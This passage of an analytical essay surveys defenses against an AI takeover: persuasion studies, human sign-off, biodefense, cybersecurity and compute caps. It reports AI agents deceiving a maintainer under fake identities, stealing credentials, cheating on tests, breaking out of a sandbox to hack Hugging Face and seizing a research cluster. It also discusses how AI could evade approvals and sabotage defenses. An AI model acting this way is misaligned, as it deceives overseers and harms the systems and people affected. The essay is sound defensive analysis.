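The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

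The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't refute it, because the participants were paid volunteers who had no reason to be on guard and little to lose by changing an opinion or giving up a few pence. A general who orders an attack or a minister who gives an AI control of a network risks losing their career, being prosecuted or starting a war. Such people also have staff who argue back, and laws limit what they may do.

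But an AI adviser could have advantages the experiments didn't test. It could talk to a minister every day for a year, know the minister's worries, and earn trust by first being right about hundreds of small matters. Hackenburg et al. note that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, and the persuaders in their experiments were all strangers. So the experiments are good evidence about strangers arguing over policy, but weak evidence in either direction about officials and their trusted advisers.

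### How quickly persuasion fades

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated their policies again, typically ten months afterwards. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

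The fading of persuasive effects is reassuring if an AI needs lasting public support, though the AI could time its campaign for the week before a vote or keep the conversations going. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last. Fading is much less reassuring if the AI needs only one irreversible act, such as an officer opening a door, because the officer's regret the next morning would come too late.

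A short warning also weakens AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that these systems may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent and did not significantly reduce people's overall trust in AI. Telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable protection. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

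If a warning also halved the 14-point effect in Hackenburg's experiments, the AI would be about as persuasive as a canvasser whose listeners had not been warned. That would be a large benefit from a few sentences of text, but it might not carry over to an official who has read the warning every morning for a year and never caught the AI misleading anyone.

### Tools for epistemic security

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, describe epistemic security as protecting the processes by which a society produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In a series of workshops on hypothetical crises, they found several weaknesses that AI could exploit. Information is so abundant that essential messages may not reach the people who need them. Closed communities reject whatever contradicts them. New technology makes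 it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. They recommend making falsehoods harder to spread and reliable sources easier to identify, and rehearsing attacks from the adversary's side. They warn against fixing weaknesses one at a time, because a fix for one can make another worse.

These weaknesses matter most in an emergency. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a hypothetical lunch hour in London when banking apps fail, queues form at cash machines, and fake reports of collapsing banks spread online. An AI could cause such a panic to distract a government, or exploit one it had not caused.

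Provenance tools are one defense against forgeries. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, and a viewer's software can check the signature. This would help a ministry decide whether a recorded order really came from the president. It would not have helped in Hackenburg's experiments, where the AI used arguments instead of forged recordings. Knowing a message's origin may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested worked better than a label, perhaps because it told people about a possible motive.

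Crowd-sourced systems such as Community Notes show a note only when people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, which makes the systems hard for one faction to capture. Researchers can measure how a note affects the spread of a post. But volunteers need time to write and rate notes, and they cannot annotate a private conversation between an AI and a general.

A personal AI that checks claims could join that conversation, and Buterin wants decision makers to have one. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. Its program reads a chat with another AI and looks for manipulation such as flattery or favoritism toward a brand. In an experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them. Without the watchdog, they followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. Immediate warnings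 lowered that to 53.7 percent. Three other versions, which briefed people beforehand or made them write a response, had no statistically significant effect.

Even with this help, 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Flattery was the hardest to notice: people flagged it 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. The warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at recognizing manipulation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly found that talking with an AI can correct false beliefs but builds no lasting skill at spotting falsehoods. Officials would therefore need the checker when they make a decision, and an attacker that disabled or corrupted it would leave them with little protection.

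Tools with modest effects on individuals can still be valuable if the AI has to persuade several people. Suppose a committee of ten can approve a dangerous system with six votes, and the AI has a 0.7 chance of persuading each member. If the members judge independently, the AI wins the vote with probability 0.85. A tool that lowered each chance to 0.5, slightly more than the best watchdog achieved, would lower that probability to 0.38. If all ten instead believe or reject the same briefing together, the tool lowers the probability only from 0.7 to 0.5. Giving members separate sources of information could therefore help as much as the tool.

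### Human approval for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the strictest decision chokepoints. The American two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a launch center for land-based missiles, two officers check that an order is authentic and then turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The rule is much better at stopping a rogue officer than a bad order. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The officers can use their codes to confirm that the order came through the proper channel, but not that the president had good reasons for it. If an AI convinced the president that missiles were on their way, two loyal officers could start a war for the AI by following every step correctly.

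In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set up no inspections and left both countries free to use AI in the sensors and analysis that a leader consults before deciding. A human could therefore keep full legal authority over the decision while AI supplied all the information behind it.

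Besides authority, the human needs evidence that the AI cannot fake, such as radar on a separate network. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and partly because he distrusted the new system. He was right, since the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An AI trying to provoke a war would know both reasons for doubt, and could get around them by faking hundreds of missiles after years of faultless warnings.

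### Approving what the machine proposes

Petrov's skepticism may be unusual. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review several experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. In a national trial with 6,474 people, up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. For high-stakes recommendations, the figure was still above 60 percent. Following good advice is not a mistake, but these people had little basis for knowing whether the advice was good.

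Asking an AI to explain its recommendations is an unreliable remedy for over-reliance. Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. This has worked for some simple decisions, but three similar interventions failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

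Repetition makes the problem worse. People get used to warnings they see often and are more likely to disregard one that interrupts another task. A reviewer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the reviewer will see one about every 25 working days, and an AI that controls the timing can send it at the end of a tiring shift. Human sign-off is therefore more credible for a few large decisions, such as connecting an AI to a weapons network, than for every step the AI takes afterwards.

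Some large decisions leave almost no time for human judgment. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and assembling advisers could leave a president ten minutes or less to decide. Drones and cyberattacks can be faster still. A commander who waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to one who doesn't, so both sides have a reason to remove the human. Commanders may also approve whole classes of action in advance, so that a human still signs off, but before anyone knows the facts.

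The alternative is to slow the AI down. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human pace and message length, it lost roughly 30 percent of its persuasive effect. A government could require AI advisers to submit short briefings, early enough for staff to check each claim. This would be practical for decisions that take weeks anyway, such as those about procurement, law or the release of a new AI, but it would be of little use once an enemy had launched missiles.

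### What one refusal proves

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an AISI test in which an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. This shows that human sign-off can stop a current AI agent that is actively trying to deceive people, but one refusal is very little evidence of how often it would. An agent that could fool 95 out of 100 maintainers would still have a 5 percent chance of being refused on its first attempt.

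The maintainer also had help from a bystander who had spotted the danger and issued a warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The bystander began to doubt his conclusion when the agent argued back under two false names, and he settled the matter by testing the code safely and examining it with another AI. Much of the success usually credited to human judgment therefore came from an independent check. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

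Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person. A second approver helps if the two judge separately. If the agent has a 0.3 chance of fooling each, it fools both with probability 0.09. But an AI that can try many targets needs only one pair to fail. If it approaches ten projects, each with its own pair of approvers, the chance that at least one accepts the code is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. Nuclear launch keys are strong partly because an attacker cannot gain control of the same missiles by fooling approvers in a less careful country.

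### Plans that need nobody's approval

A chokepoint such as human sign-off protects only against plans that have to pass through it. In the AISI test, the agent also tried to steal login details that would have let it accept its own code and bypass the person who could refuse it. In the route model, even a perfect veto over the social route leaves the engineering route open.

Epistemic security has the same limit during an attack. If an AI can release a pathogen from a laboratory it controls, its attack doesn't depend on whether voters, ministers and generals believe what it tells them. Their judgment matters earlier, when they decide whether to build such an AI, how much equipment to give it, and whether to switch it off. Requiring human sign-off on the use of soldiers and police would still help against a coup by people, even if it could not stop this kind of AI.

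Designers can make some of the machines an AI would need for a technological takeover depend on human approval. A machine that makes DNA could require a physical key for each order, and a robot factory could stop unless two people in the building restarted it every day. These locks work against an AI that cannot persuade or bribe the key holders, but only while it depends on machines that people built and still guard. Once it can build its own laboratory or factory, it has no reason to include the locks.

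## Would biological and physical defenses hold, and who would build them?

If an AI can attack without anyone's approval, defenses have to counter the attack itself. Physical defenses do this regardless of who the attacker is or whether it has deceived the people being protected, so they become more valuable as an AI needs less human cooperation.

Biological defenses also make threats less effective. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that an AI could resist a shutdown by claiming to have biological weapons that could kill everyone. His guest, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, runs the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He thinks good defenses would make such weapons less appealing to an AI and would let people fight back, since nobody can go shut down a data center if it isn't safe to leave home.

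Some physical defenses still depend on what people believe. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022) distinguishes active defenses, such as masks and tests, which people must choose to use, from passive ones, such as ventilation and germicidal lamps, which protect people without any action on their part. An AI that convinced the public an outbreak was a hoax could keep people from wearing masks, but lamps that were already installed would keep working.

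### Masks and clean air

Snyder-Beattie's first line of defense is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask with replaceable filters. He says it removes 99 percent of particles, fits about 90 percent of faces without training, works for six months on one set of filters and keeps for 20 years in storage. A model without an exhalation valve also filters the air the wearer breathes out, so if two people each wear one, the amount of virus passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100).

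The second mask matters for a disease as contagious as measles. Esvelt estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to up to 10,000 infectious units of virus. One mask would let through about 100, and two masks about one. He wants better equipment for essential workers, probably a powered respirator that blows filtered air to the face and still protects a wearer who lifts it to adjust the fit. He estimates that even this would let 1 to 6 units through, so he suggests adding small germicidal lights. As of 2022, nobody had developed affordable equipment this good.

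People also have to take masks off to eat and sleep. If a mask cuts exposure 100-fold, but the wearer takes it off for 10 percent of the time they spend near the germ, total exposure falls only about 9-fold. Clean buildings protect people during those gaps. If their air carries a thirtieth as many live germs, total exposure falls about 81-fold.

Snyder-Beattie estimates that glycol vapor, a chemical in theatrical fog that damages germs and dries them out, could realistically reduce germs thirtyfold. Experiments in military barracks in the 1940s achieved a reduction of about 10,000-fold, but in an ordinary building the vapor escapes as air moves in and out. He considers the vapor very safe, though he wants more studies of long-term exposure.

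Filters are the simpler option. A fan that pushes outdoor air through a fine filter also raises the pressure indoors, which keeps unfiltered air from leaking in through cracks. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough for this. Laboratories use plastic sheeting, filters and careful handling to keep mice without immune systems alive, and these mice cost only about ten times as much as ordinary ones. This is good evidence for the principle, but trained staff run those laboratories, and nobody had tested whether families could do the same with improvised equipment.

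Germicidal lamps require the least from a building's occupants. Light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometers kills germs but does not penetrate the outermost layer of human skin and eyes. According to Esvelt, each 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter removes about 90 percent of the live germs in the air. In 2022 one American safety body allowed a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimeter. Lamps that spread this dose evenly over eight hours would take one to two minutes to remove 90 percent of the germs. That is fast enough to clean the air in a room, but a breath might reach someone across a table in one second, and the lamps would remove only 2 to 4 percent of its germs in that time. An international body allowed only 23 millijoules, and at that dose removing 90 percent would take 20 to 40 minutes.

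Esvelt therefore expects that such lamps alone would not be enough against a new disease as contagious as measles. Brighter lamps that switch on when someone speaks or coughs might be enough, if further studies show that they are safe. When he wrote, researchers had shown that the light kills germs, but they had not measured how much disease it prevents among people who live or work under it.

### Early warning, food, water and power

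The genetic monitoring that Buterin proposes already exists on a small scale, as untargeted sequencing of samples such as sewage. A sequence that becomes exponentially more common is the sign of a spreading pathogen. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, since renamed SecureBio Detection, covered more than 20 American sewage systems in 2025. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1 percent of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good".

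Catching an outbreak at 0.1 percent instead would cost roughly ten times as much, because the laboratory would have to sequence about ten times as much material. The warning would come about 3.3 doublings earlier, which is only 10 days for a disease that doubles every three days but more than three months for one that doubles every month. Snyder-Beattie likewise thinks sequencing is useful mainly against slow, silent diseases like HIV, which spread for decades before anyone discovered it. He expects traditional methods to be better at containing a fast outbreak.

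Even with a prompt warning, people would wait months for a vaccine. International plans aim to have one 100 days after scientists sequence a new virus. Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of being sequenced. Masks and clean air have to protect people until a vaccine is available.

Defenses don't have to protect everyone equally. Society can survive a long outbreak if food, water, power and policing continue, and Esvelt calculates that the people who provide them make up only 4.6 percent of the US population. Adding workers in healthcare and critical manufacturing raises the figure to just over 10 percent. He wants governments to identify these workers in advance, give them the best equipment and stockpile parts that would be hard to replace if world trade stopped. Operators could run some systems remotely, and Snyder-Beattie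 suggests that power station staff could live at work.

Food is less of a problem than it seems, at least in the United States. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the country's supply chain holds at least 18 months of food, much of it meant for animals, while many European countries have closer to six months. If every crop died, bacteria that eat natural gas could feed all Americans, using about 15 percent of the country's gas production and 6 percent of its electricity. But food would then depend on pipelines and the power grid, which an AI might attack.

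The lamp and sequencing costs below come from Esvelt. The other costs come from Snyder-Beattie, who corrected several of his figures after the interview. For example, he raised his estimate for the food plants from $200 billion to about $500 billion.

| Defense | Estimated cost | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable masks | About $10 each at scale, against $50 in shops | One known order, from the US Defense Department |
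| Germicidal lamps | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square meters | Not widespread |
| Glycol vapor | Not estimated, but industry already makes large amounts | No distribution plan |
| Sewage sequencing | Under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry | More than 20 US sewage systems |
| Food from natural gas | About $500 billion to feed the United States | Commercial plants making fish feed |

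Whether these prices are low enough depends on what an attack costs. The online summary *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports a RAND team's conclusion that biology currently favors the attacker. Snyder-Beattie agrees that attacking costs less. After 2001 the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, and he thinks an attack could cost a thousandth of that or less. But a vaccine protects against one disease, while the same mask protects against nearly everything people breathe in. A pathogen also has to reach people physically and can't get through a wall or a good filter, so an attacker can spend far less than the defender and still fail.

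### Plans against human attackers

Two American strategies from August 2026 combine some of these defenses with many others. RAND's nine measures fall into four groups:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
- one that widens the screening of products and customers
- three that aim to deter attackers, through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks
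- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs

Only early warning and rapid response act on an outbreak. The other seven defenses work through companies, investigators and officials, so they are societal even though their purpose is to stop a biological attack. A government could therefore carry out most of a biosecurity strategy and still leave its population with little protection once a pathogen was in the air.

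Harvard's Belfer Center published the other strategy, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It covers prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Its prevention measures are also largely rules, such as those for AI models, biological data, laboratories and DNA orders. The resilience chapter is closer to physical defense, with sections on response infrastructure and supply chains.

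Both strategies mainly address people who misuse AI, so some of their measures would be less effective against an AI acting alone. Restricting access to a dangerous model doesn't help if that model is the attacker. Monitoring would still be useful, as long as the AI could not tamper with the monitor. Early warning and outbreak response would apply almost unchanged.

Attribution is a weaker deterrent against an AI than against a government, because the threat of retaliation would hardly restrain an AI that already expects deletion. Esvelt similarly distinguishes extremists, who want a weapon to make threats, from zealots, who want to use it. Zealots give up only if they believe that every available attack will fail. Attribution could still help people decide which AI system to shut down.

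States also avoid contagious weapons because the disease would spread back to their own people. An AI can't catch a disease, so this risk would restrain it only while it still needed human workers.

How well ordinary pandemic defenses would work against an AI's attack also depends on how new the pathogen is. Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that current AI tools can help people modify known viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, and that attackers still need the biology supply chain. He concludes that defense should rest mainly on the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. His argument is about the near term, so it would not reassure Yudkowsky, who is worried about much more capable systems. But masks and filters depend less than vaccines on the virus being a known one, because they don't have to be designed for a particular virus.

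### Drones, blackouts and repeated attacks

Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that an AI might not rely on pathogens alone, and that cyberattacks or drones that hunt people down would make his plan "substantially more complicated". He also says the plan would not hold up well if a nuclear war destroyed infrastructure first, although masks already in people's homes would still work and would help against fallout.

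One reply is that blocking pathogens removes a weapon that can kill many people with unusually few resources. Snyder-Beattie fears new poisons less than new germs because a poison does not copy itself, so the attacker has to deliver it to every victim. Drones do not copy themselves either. An AI that wanted to kill millions of people with them would need factories, materials and transport, which defenders have a better chance of noticing and destroying.

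Biological defenses have this advantage only while robots are scarce. Suppose an AI would have a 0.5 chance of taking over with a pathogen and a 0.1 chance with drones, and would choose the method more likely to succeed. If masks and clean air lower the chance with a pathogen to 0.2, the overall risk also falls to 0.2. If robot factories later raise the chance with drones to 0.5, the AI can switch to drones, and the risk returns to 0.5. In a world like that of *AI 2027*, with a million new robots a month, biological defenses would need to be paired with equally good defenses against drones.

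Repeated attacks are a harder problem. Wiblin asked what would happen if the attacker released a new disease every month, and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that his plan assumes somebody stops the attacker after the first attack. That assumption is reasonable for a terrorist group or a small state, since the whole world would turn against it, but an AI hidden on many servers could be much harder to stop. General defenses would still work against each new germ, but people, including the workers who maintain power and water, would have to keep wearing masks indefinitely. The time the plan gains is useful only if people can find the AI and shut it down.

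### If AI designs or runs the defenses

Another objection is that preparing now is pointless because a trustworthy superintelligence would invent better protection than masks, and a hostile one would get around them.

Snyder-Beattie replies that AI speeds up design much more than it speeds up manufacturing. A friendly AI might devise an excellent plan within hours, but people would still have to make and deliver hundreds of millions of masks and filters. A hostile AI has less to manufacture, because a pathogen copies itself. The hostile AI could therefore win even against a smarter friendly AI if the defenses were not already in place. He also thinks the hostile AI may be well short of superintelligence, and may gamble on an early attack because it expects stronger rivals soon.

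Snyder-Beattie hopes that, in the long run, AI will help defenders more than attackers. Anything that reproduces has to take in material and run delicate machinery, so some molecule should jam it, as an antibiotic jams a bacterium. Defenders can study the germ after its release and choose several weak points to attack. He considers this speculative and does not expect the necessary tools within two and a half years, his target for putting the rest of the plan in place.

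Relying on AI for defense also gives a hostile system a chance to sabotage it. Snyder-Beattie imagines a system that tells people they are making countermeasures when they are really making the next weapon. A mask is hard to sabotage because its owner can check the seal by hand and an independent laboratory can test the filter. Other defenses are easier to corrupt. Esvelt proposes phone software that warns people when an infection is approaching through their network of contacts, and Snyder-Beattie suggests that a language model could look at photographs of a house and explain how to seal it. A hostile AI that controlled either tool could falsely reassure the people who relied on it.

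These defenses would be harder for an AI to corrupt if their essential parts were simple and different people checked them. Experts could test instructions for sealing a house and print them before any emergency. Two laboratories with different software could analyze the same sewage and raise the alarm if either found a genetic sequence becoming more common. This would produce more false alarms, but an AI would have to corrupt both laboratories to hide an outbreak.

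### Who would pay?

Governments were warned before Covid-19. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened, warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At that rate, preparing the whole world would cost roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made since the 2009 flu pandemic. Even after Covid-19, they funded only a fraction of what experts had requested.

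The same thing has happened within the United States. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has urged the government to adopt its recommendations since 2015, and was still doing so in the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that many experts see the country as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. New money might not go to masks or clean air, either. Esvelt notes that over two thirds of the funds requested for a recent American pandemic plan were for biomedicine.

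Governments spend heavily after a shock. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for almost its entire population. Snyder-Beattie adds that the country was spending about 41 percent of its national income on the war at the end of the Second World War. But voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation, and if money arrives only after an attack, a mask factory will still take months to build.

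Private buyers could stockpile some masks without waiting for a government. Snyder-Beattie estimates that philanthropists could stockpile 30 million for $300 million, nearly enough for the tenth of Americans whom Esvelt counts as essential workers. The $300 million is about 1 percent of the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has promised for health and AI resilience. Masks for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over their 20-year life, compared with the roughly $10 billion a year that the country spends on missile defense.

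Employers might pay for lamps to reduce sick leave, but the case is weak at 2022 prices. If each office worker takes up 10 square meters, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker per year. Esvelt puts the economic loss from common infections at about $2,000 per worker, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. He expected LEDs to become much cheaper than current lamps, but they first had to become at least 50 times more efficient.

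The shortage of people may be as serious as the shortage of money. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie counted about three people working full time on the mask project, 10 to 12 on sequencing, and none on distributing glycol vapor or improvising air filters. A few large donors could raise these numbers quickly, so this problem is easier to solve than winning a vote in every legislature.

Once a defense is in place, its need for political support depends on who holds it. People can wear masks they keep at home without anyone's permission, but an official has to release masks from a federal warehouse. Filters and lamps keep running without further political decisions, though somebody has to pay for electricity and replacements. Sequencing needs a budget every year and a government willing to act on the alarm. An AI with enough influence over one ministry could keep the warehouse shut or have the alarm dismissed,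 but taking masks away from 100 million homes would be much harder.

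## Can cybersecurity, compute limits and shutdown stop either route?

Masks and clean air only give people more time to stop the AI. One way to stop it is to target the machines it runs on. Whether it is persuading ministers or designing a pathogen, an AI needs chips, electricity and usually a network, and it still needs them after robots have replaced its human helpers.

In the route model, even the independent technical route therefore requires access to machines. If q, the chance that the AI has such a route, is 0.5, the earlier figures give a takeover risk of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Halving the AI's chance of getting supplies from people lowers the risk to 0.6. Halving its chance of getting and keeping machines halves the risk at any value of q, in this case to about 0.38. Cybersecurity, compute limits and emergency shutdown all target access to machines, but an AI that already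 runs in its owner's data center has much of the access it needs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the lab was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found flaws in shared software, reached the internet and began leaving each other messages. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

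OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. These totals are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact their report.

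The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks and soon worked out the expected answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to also check how they had found each answer. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

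The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not explain. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the runs in response to a security alert, and the next day its investigators connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents got this far without political influence or human helpers. One proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected this as manipulating a real person. So an AI can take the early technical steps of an attack without anyone's cooperation. But the agents were trying to get a test score, not take over, and OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. They also didn't have to build anything, so the incident is little evidence of whether an AI could run laboratories or factories without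 people, which is the harder part of a high q.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. Some agents had also refused to join in. These signs are encouraging, but the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. A 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

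### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The incident also provides evidence about finding and fixing software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to turn it into a working attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers for 700 of the 898 tasks. During the incident, agents also discovered previously unreported flaws in software at both companies.

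Defenders can use the same skills. OpenAI is investing in having its models continuously attack its own barriers so that staff can repair the weak points. It also told a software supplier about one of the flaws, which could help protect the supplier's other customers. But although OpenAI's security team began closing the holes it knew about on July 5 and had rebuilt the affected system by July 8, agents were back on the internet that same day.

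Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whereas Buterin and Naam expect software to favor defenders eventually. Both views could be right, because AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up installing repairs. Suppose a power company needs 90 days to install a repair because it can restart its equipment only during planned maintenance. If attackers need 100 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, the company is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 89 days. A cloud company that installs repairs overnight would hardly be affected.

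The best investment may therefore be to fund staff and spare machines for the owners of old equipment, so they can install repairs quickly. Another defense is to give AI systems only the access their tasks require, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, advise organizations to consider everything a tool would let an AI do before giving the AI that tool. Limiting access helps even if the AI is better at hacking than its guards, but competition pushes companies to grant more access because it makes an AI more useful.

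### Counting and inspecting chips

Compute limits could keep people from building a more dangerous AI at all. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. Their agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using current AI.

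The cap applies to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers could do runs of up to 10²² operations freely. They would need approval and monitoring for larger ones, and could not do any above 10²⁴. That is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. To enforce the cap, a coalition led by the United States and China would:

1. find existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers
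2. track new chips from the few factories that can make them
3. move every group of more than 16 leading chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored data centers
4. inspect those data centers to see whether the chips are training new AI or running existing models

The 16-chip limit makes sense given the cap. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 chips need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors could therefore focus on larger groups of chips without missing much.

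A cap on training computation would become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, then after three years a run at the cap could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit some AI research, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, which can be traced through factories and electricity use.

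The time gained by a pause also depends on which countries take part. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, cost industry money, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the current race does. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts consulted in early 2025 had little optimism about most of the legal measures they reviewed, and grew more skeptical over three rounds of questions.

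All of these controls depend on governments that still act for their citizens. Police and intelligence agencies can find hidden chips, but a government that wants a secret project can tell them not to look. Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody has to impose the penalty. An executive council that starts with just two members, the United States and China, could change the cap's thresholds. Such a small council can react quickly, but an AI would have to win over only two governments to get the cap raised. In *AI 2027*, AI systems have that much influence by 2029.

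A cap on computing power is mainly useful before the dangerous training run, when institutions are probably also at their strongest. It does little to stop an AI that already exists, because running an AI takes far less computing power than training it. Monitored data centers and customer checks at cloud providers could still help people notice such an AI.

### Sabotage in place of trust

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that countries would keep to an AI moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They call a treaty without verification "toothless". They think countries will instead threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country would have reason to attack a rival's project whether it feared that the rival would keep control of its AI or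 lose it.

The attacks could start with spying and secret interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with missiles aimed at data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these attacks to be hard to prevent. Moving a data center underground, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep a crisis from becoming a war, they want countries to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data center that is only running an ordinary chatbot. An off-switch could eventually let several countries jointly stop a project.

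They also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by recording shipments, checking inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. This is mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists, but the same records would help a government find the machines a rogue AI was using.

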